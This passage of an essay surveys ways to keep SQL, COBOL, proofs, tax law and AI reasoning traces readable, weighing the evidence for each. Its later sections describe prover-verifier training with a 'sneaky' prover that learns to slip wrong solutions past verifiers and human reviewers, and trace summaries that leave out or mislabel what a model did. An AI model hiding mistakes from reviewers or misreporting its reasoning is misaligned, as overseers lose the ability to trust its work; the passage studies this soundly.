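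The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Proof checkers do not test for this. On 25 November Douglas and colleagues released the rest of OpenAI's material before reviewing it, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems they already knew about.

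## Ways of structuring a text that have kept it readable

People don't have to read a proof if a proof checker can check it, but they do have to read COBOL programs, tax laws and reasoning traces. Writers have tried to keep these texts readable with practices such as naming parts of the text, putting steps in order, and adding comments or summaries. Researchers have tested some of these practices on readers and some only on writers. For others, the evidence is mostly anecdotes and opinions.

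### Naming intermediate results

Suppose a company wants to list the customers who have paid it more than 1,000 in total. Many people would put one query inside another:

```
SELECT customer
FROM (SELECT customer, SUM(amount) AS total
      FROM payments
      GROUP BY customer) AS totals
WHERE total > 1000
```

The inner query adds up each customer's payments. Its name, `totals`, comes after the closing bracket, so a reader has to find where the inner query begins and ends to know what the name refers to. A named subquery puts the name first and removes the nesting:

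```
WITH totals AS (SELECT customer, SUM(amount) AS total
                FROM payments
                GROUP BY customer)
SELECT customer FROM totals WHERE total > 1000
```

The name also keeps the same meaning throughout the query, unlike RATE in the invoice program.

In *An Empirical Study on the Possible Positive Effect of Imperative Constructs*, Davulcu, Hanenberg and colleagues (2023) suspected that students avoid SQL's WITH because it doesn't look like a series of steps. They let students write `totals = (...);` instead, which converts to WITH almost word for word. Each of 24 students solved one long task in standard SQL and another using this assignment syntax. One task was to find an insurer's unprofitable customers by working out three quantities in turn.

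The students took 58 minutes on average in standard SQL and 30 with assignments, and all but one were faster with assignments. In standard SQL, nobody used WITH, although everyone had passed a database course and could search the internet. Most finished one query and then copied it into the next, and half visibly struggled to name the copied queries or to decide which clause each part belonged in.

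The experiment therefore compared named queries with nested ones, but not with queries that used WITH. Showing students the new notation may have prompted them to divide up the problem, and the task descriptions were already divided into named steps. The students were also writing queries rather than auditing them. Davulcu and colleagues considered a reading test but expected a smaller benefit, because they thought names help most when people have to change a query. Names also give readers more to look up, as the students who disliked turning pages to find macros had complained.

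### Writing steps in the order they apply

Even with named subqueries, a reader has to start each query at FROM, which comes after SELECT. Shute, Bales and colleagues (2024), in *SQL Has Problems. We Can Fix Them*, describe a remedy that they built at Google, called pipe syntax. Their first example is query 13 of TPC-H, a standard set of queries for comparing databases. It counts how many customers have placed no orders, one order, two orders and so on, ignoring orders with certain words in their comments. With plainer names, the standard version is:

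```
SELECT orders_placed, COUNT(*) AS how_many
FROM (
    SELECT customer.id, COUNT(orders.id) AS orders_placed
    FROM customer LEFT OUTER JOIN orders
        ON customer.id = orders.customer_id
        AND orders.comment NOT LIKE '%unusual%packages%'
    GROUP BY customer.id
) AS per_customer
GROUP BY orders_placed
ORDER BY how_many DESC, orders_placed DESC;
```

The work begins on the fourth line, and the reader has to follow it outwards in both directions. In pipe syntax, the symbol `|>` passes a table from one step to the next:

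```
FROM customer
|> LEFT OUTER JOIN orders
     ON customer.id = orders.customer_id
     AND orders.comment NOT LIKE '%unusual%packages%'
|> AGGREGATE COUNT(orders.id) AS orders_placed
     GROUP BY customer.id
|> AGGREGATE COUNT(*) AS how_many
     GROUP BY orders_placed
|> ORDER BY how_many DESC, orders_placed DESC;
```

Suppose Ann and Bob have each placed two ordinary orders and Cat has placed none:

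| After this step | The table contains |
|---|---|
| Join | Ann's two orders, Bob's two orders, and a row for Cat with the order left blank |
| First AGGREGATE | Ann 2, Bob 2, Cat 0 |
| Second AGGREGATE | Two customers with 2 orders, one customer with 0 |

Each step in a piped query can use only the previous step's table and whatever its own line mentions, so a reader doesn't have to search the rest of the query for other things that affect it. An auditor can also run the query up to any pipe and look at the result.

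An editor might tidy the query by moving the condition on comments into its own WHERE step after the join. The query would read just as naturally, but it would leave Cat out of the count. Cat's row has no comment, so the condition is neither true nor false, and WHERE keeps only rows for which it is true.

Shute and colleagues kept SQL's English-like keywords, calling them "an anachronism, but we can live with it". They changed only how the clauses fit together, which they considered the real problem. Use of pipe syntax at Google grew over its first six months, and some users said they loved it, but the designers had not yet run a formal user study. They also expected pipe syntax to help people check queries written by AI models, but had not tested this. The best experimental support for writing queries in steps is still Welty and Stemple's from 1981, and it too involved writing queries.

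Pipe syntax suits a linear sequence of steps better than a query with branches. For example, the query about drinkers with unique sets of beers would still need nested NOT EXISTS blocks.

*Hard to Read, Hard to Maintain?* (Anderson, Panduman and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates this kind of rewriting. The tool translates SQL into Wvlet, a language that also follows the order of the steps. It removes needless nesting and turns repeated passages into shared, named ones. The researchers reported that 75.7% of 138,993 queries on a commercial data warehouse had one query nested inside another.

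TPC-H query 11, for example, finds parts that account for more than 0.01% of the value of the stock held by German suppliers. In SQL, the writer has to combine the same three tables twice, once to value each part and once to value the whole stock. The tool's version combines them once and refers to the result twice, which shortens the query from 74 tokens to 64. A score for avoiding repetition rises from 0.077 to 0.778, and a score for putting steps in order rises from 0.667 to 1, the maximum.

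No one tested the rewritten queries on human readers, though, and the scores measure the same features the tool changes, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The tool also names the shared passage `auto_filter`. A reader has to look inside to learn that it is about German suppliers, which would have been clear from a name like `german_stock`.

The tool runs the old and new versions of a query on sample data and compares the results to check that it hasn't changed the query's meaning. This should catch many mistakes, but queries with different meanings can return the same results on some samples, as the full and shortened versions of the drinkers query could.

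### Explicit endings in COBOL

COBOL got END-IF only after years of argument about the 1985 standard. In 1981 an executive at Travelers Insurance, which had about 40 million lines of COBOL, threatened to sue the standards committee over the cost of converting old programs.

Fiorello and Cugini's *Cost-Benefit Impact Study on the Adoption of the Draft Proposed Revised X3.23* (1983) estimated what the revision would mean for the US government, using interviews with staff at nine agencies and an analysis of 1,068 programs. Of all the proposed changes, the interviewees most often expected explicit endings to improve programming. Without explicit endings, a programmer who wanted to group statements inside a condition sometimes had to move them to a separate paragraph and PERFORM it, so the reader had to look elsewhere for them.

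| Effect over ten years | 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Savings in writing programs | $36.1 million |
| Savings in maintaining programs | $54.1 million |
| Cost of converting old programs | $17.9 million |

These savings are for the whole revision, which also included a statement for choosing among many cases and a way to divide large programs into smaller ones. They also depend on Fiorello and Cugini's assumptions that the new features would save 5% of the time spent coding new programs and 1% of maintenance work, and that use of the features would grow by ten percentage points a year. Assuming 2% for maintenance instead would double the estimated maintenance savings. Even an effect of $100 million would have been only 0.3% of federal programmers' salaries over the period.

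The estimate is good evidence that experienced staff wanted explicit endings, but not that readers made fewer mistakes with them. The experiments by Sime, Green and Guest are much better evidence of fewer mistakes, although they used tiny programs. The AND/OR tables for aircraft collision avoidance also made scope visible by giving each alternative its own column.

The new endings, such as END-IF, were optional, and a period still closed every open condition. Old programs therefore kept working, but anyone reading a program that mixes the two styles has to know both rules. END-IF also doesn't reduce the number of conditions.

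### Procedures and comments

When Fiorello and Cugini asked agencies about their biggest problem in converting programs, most named a lack of documentation. One interviewee called this "portability of programs between programmers". END-IF shows a new programmer where a condition stops, but not why somebody wrote the condition.

In 1988 the computer scientist Ted Tenny published an experiment on procedures (named blocks that a program can call) and comments as ways to make a program's purpose clearer. Tenny prepared six versions of one program in PL/I, a language for business and scientific work. Two had no procedures, two had procedures inside the main program, and two had them outside it. In each pair, only one version had comments. Students read a version and answered questions about it.

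Tenny tested students on versions of one program that they could read in a single sitting. The version with comments but no procedures was the easiest to read, and the version with neither was the hardest. Dividing a text into named parts is therefore not always the best way to explain it. Procedures make the reader jump around, while an undivided program presents the steps in order, and comments can supply the explanations that procedure names would otherwise give. But nobody can hold all the steps of a 10,000-line program in mind, so procedures would probably matter more in a program of that length.

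Comments take little effort to write, but they are easy to neglect because a compiler ignores them. A programmer might have put "Update the stock record" above the three statements in IBM's furniture program. A reader who trusted that comment would be less likely to notice that the number of desks never changes.

### Proofs and laws in layers

Leslie Lamport, the computer scientist who created TLA+, proposed in the 1990s that mathematicians write their proofs in numbered levels. A very small example would be:

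```
1. If a and b are odd numbers, a + b is even.
   1.1. a = 2i + 1 and b = 2j + 1 for some whole numbers i and j.
        Reason: the definition of an odd number.
   1.2. a + b = 2(i + j + 1).
        Reason: 1.1 and arithmetic.
   1.3. a + b is even.
        Reason: 1.2 and the definition of an even number.
```

In a longer proof, a step like 1.2 might have ten smaller steps beneath it, which a reader can skip unless they doubt 1.2. Each reason lists the steps it depends on, so the reader doesn't have to guess which earlier statements matter.

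Lamport's most persuasive evidence is an anecdote about a textbook proof of a well-known theorem in set theory. While expanding the proof, Lamport found that it was wrong. About 20 years later, Lamport read it several times without seeing the error, then found it again within minutes of starting to rewrite the proof in levels. The format clearly helped Lamport, who was already an expert. In a test of a related format devised by the mathematician Uri Leron, students who read structured proofs were better at recognizing a good summary, but not at answering other questions about the proof. Structured proofs are also longer and take more work to write.

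Layers caused trouble for the TCAS II team because the hidden details were part of the rules themselves, and reviewers couldn't understand conditions that referred to hidden states. Lamport's layers avoid this problem because the upper level contains the whole claim, and the lower levels contain only the reasons for believing it.

Catala, a programming language from the French research institute Inria, places law and code side by side. A lawyer and a programmer go through a statute together and write the code for each passage directly beneath it. In the United States, for example, people who sell their home can exclude some of the profit from their taxable income. Two of the rules, with the law paraphrased and the code slightly simplified, would look like this:

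> The excluded gain may not be more than $250,000.

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000
```

> For certain couples who file a joint return, the limit is $500,000.

```
exception definition gain_cap
  under condition qualifying_joint_return
  consequence equals $500,000
```

Suppose a couple makes $400,000 on their home. If they qualify for the higher limit, they can exclude all of it. Otherwise they can exclude $250,000 and owe tax on the other $150,000. The word `exception` in the program makes the relation between the two rules explicit, whereas a reader of the statute has to work it out. If two exceptions apply to the same case and neither has priority, the program stops with an error. The two airliner rules that set the speed mode to both "Default" and "Economy" would have caused this error as soon as somebody ran a case where both applied.

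Catala's designers reported in 2021 that they had translated the French rules on family benefits and found a bug in the official implementation. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a lawyer could audit the code without a programmer. The method also needs both a lawyer and a programmer for every passage, and somebody has to change the code when the legislature amends the law.

### Rewriting a body of tax law

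From the mid-1990s to 2010, the British government's Tax Law Rewrite tried to make the country's direct tax laws clearer without changing their general effect. It produced seven acts of Parliament. The drafters used shorter sentences and more modern words, brought related rules together, and set out some calculations as numbered steps.

Section 23 of the Income Tax Act 2007 is a good example. It gives seven steps for finding out how much income tax a person owes. Suppose someone has an income of £40,000, reliefs of £2,000 and allowances of £10,000, and pays a single rate of 20%:

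1. Add up the income. The result, "total income", is £40,000.
2. Deduct the reliefs. The result, "net income", is £38,000.
3. Deduct the allowances, which leaves £28,000.
4. Apply the tax rate, which gives £5,600.
5. Add together the amounts from step 4, if there are several rates.
6. Subtract any tax reductions.
7. Add any other tax that is due.

The section names its intermediate results and puts the steps in order, like a well-organized query. Other sections can then use "net income" without explaining it again.

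The research company Ipsos MORI reviewed the rewritten income tax laws for the tax authority in 2011. Users generally considered them clearer, but the review studied their opinions. A stronger test would be to give tax advisers the old and new versions of the same rules and compare their answers on real cases. The experiments on simplified contracts did something similar with short passages.

A rewrite on this scale also takes a lot of work. Advisers who knew the old acts by heart had to learn where everything had gone. The drafters had to consult widely and list the minor changes they made to the law, because any new wording might alter someone's tax bill. The Income Tax Act 2007 still had more than 1,000 sections when Parliament passed it. The drafters could reorganize the reliefs and exceptions, but abolishing them would have meant changing tax policy, which was not their job.

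### Giving a reasoning trace chapters

*ReTrace* does something similar for reasoning traces. A second AI model divides a trace by DeepSeek R1 into consecutive phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking or revising it, and giving the final answer. The second model also labels and summarizes each phase and the smaller parts within it. The reader sees the summaries first and can click down to the original sentences. One of the two available displays shows the phases as boxes, and the other shows them as a timeline.

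Eighteen people each read three traces, one as plain text and one in each display, and answered nine questions about each. The problems were a sum, a question about a medieval war, and a puzzle about four houses.

| Measure | Plain text | Boxes | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reader's summary, from 0 to 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Workload, where lower is better | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
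| Readers who found where the model became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Readers who judged the answer correctly | 17 | 17 | 16 |

The first two rows give medians. Only the boxes reduced workload by a statistically significant amount, and neither display saved a significant amount of time. Readers were also far better at estimating how much of the trace was checking, but both displays showed them that proportion directly.

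All but one participant preferred a display to plain text, which one of them compared to "a book without chapters". The displays are a promising way to reduce the exhaustion that readers of raw traces reported. They didn't help people judge answers, but only one reader had misjudged an answer with plain text, so there was almost no room for improvement. A better test would use harder problems with planted errors.

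### Training models to write checkable solutions

A display leaves the trace's own wording as it is. Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics. They repeated three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
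2. A large model, the prover, practises a helpful role and a sneaky one. The helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the latest solutions.

The sneaky role matters because a verifier that had only seen honest work might accept anything tidy. Ideally, training would produce two properties. If v is the verifier's score, from 0 for rejection to 1 for acceptance, they are:

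- Completeness: the helpful prover's solution is always correct, and v = 1.
- Soundness: if any prover of the same kind writes a wrong solution, v = 0.

Real models only come close to this. Kirchner and colleagues then had people judge solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, so work that was easier for a small model to check was also easier for people. But they judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately. A developer who uses this method therefore also trains a model to hide mistakes from human reviewers.

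The method made the helpful prover less accurate as well, which Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". According to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this cost by dividing the work. One model, the solver, concentrates on getting the right answer, and another, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. They tested this on school mathematics with small, older models:

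| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained much as in 2024 | 22.3% |

Using the translator barely reduced accuracy. The comparison with the single model may exaggerate the benefit because, as Kim and Lee acknowledge, that model had no chance to reason before writing its solution. They noticed that the translations became shorter and better structured over the rounds, but didn't test them on people.

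They also call a translation "faithful" if it has the same final answer as the solver's solution, which is a much weaker requirement than reflecting how the solver got there. Given the triangle trace with Newton's invented law, a translator could write a perfect three-line calculation ending in 5. That translation would be better than the trace for checking whether the answer is right, but worse for judging whether the model can be trusted with triangles, because it leaves out the invented law.

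The translator must also keep the solver's answer when that answer is wrong, which happened 43% of the time here. The training discourages very convincing translations of wrong solutions, but in real use nobody knows in advance which solutions are wrong.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a related method by Amit and colleagues, in which a fixed verifier designed by people questions the model about each answer. This is useful when someone can write down exactly what to check. According to the paper, when a person does the checking, they may misjudge even a prescribed check, and an honest model may fail to answer a legitimate question well.

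### What a summary leaves out

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) points out that the summaries AI companies show to users are only a small fraction of the hidden trace, and that a cheaper, less capable model typically writes them. A summary of the triangle trace might be "The model applied the Pythagorean theorem and found 5." This is true, but it leaves out the calculation that ended in 2.92.

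A summary can also misrepresent the model's work. In an example from *ReTrace*, R1 works out how much more money Betty needs for a $100 wallet. It gets $5, repeats the calculation and gets $5 again. The display labels the repetition "Correction", although the designers reserve that label for places where the model fixes something and use "Re-examine" for checking that changes nothing. A reader who saw only the labels would think the model had made a mistake and fixed it.

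*ReTrace* lets a suspicious reader click on the label to see what happened. If a product hides the trace, its users have to rely on the company to check the summaries. The company could do this by planting known errors in a few hundred traces and counting how many errors the summaries mention. If the summaries left out half of the errors, users couldn't find those by reading more carefully.

### Comparing the practices

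| Practice | Difficulty it removes | Evidence | Tried on AI-written text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming intermediate results | Nested queries | Strong for speed of writing, from one experiment; little for reading | Not in that experiment |
| Steps in the order they apply | Reading from the inside outwards | Moderate for writing; usage figures and computed scores for newer systems | Suggested for AI-written SQL, but not tested |
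| Explicit endings | Unclear scope | Good in tiny programs; only estimates for real COBOL | No |
| Comments | Unclear purpose | One experiment with students and one program | No |
| Structured proofs | Too much detail at once, unstated dependencies | An expert's experience; mixed results for a related format | No |
| Law beside code | Unclear links between rules and exceptions | Case report | No |
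| Rewriting tax law | Long sentences, scattered rules | Users' opinions | No |
| Phases and summaries for traces | Losing one's place in a long text | Fairly good for effort; no gain in judging answers to easy problems | Yes |
| Training for checkable solutions | Steps that a weaker reader can't check | Human test of the 2024 method on school mathematics; none for the translator | Yes |
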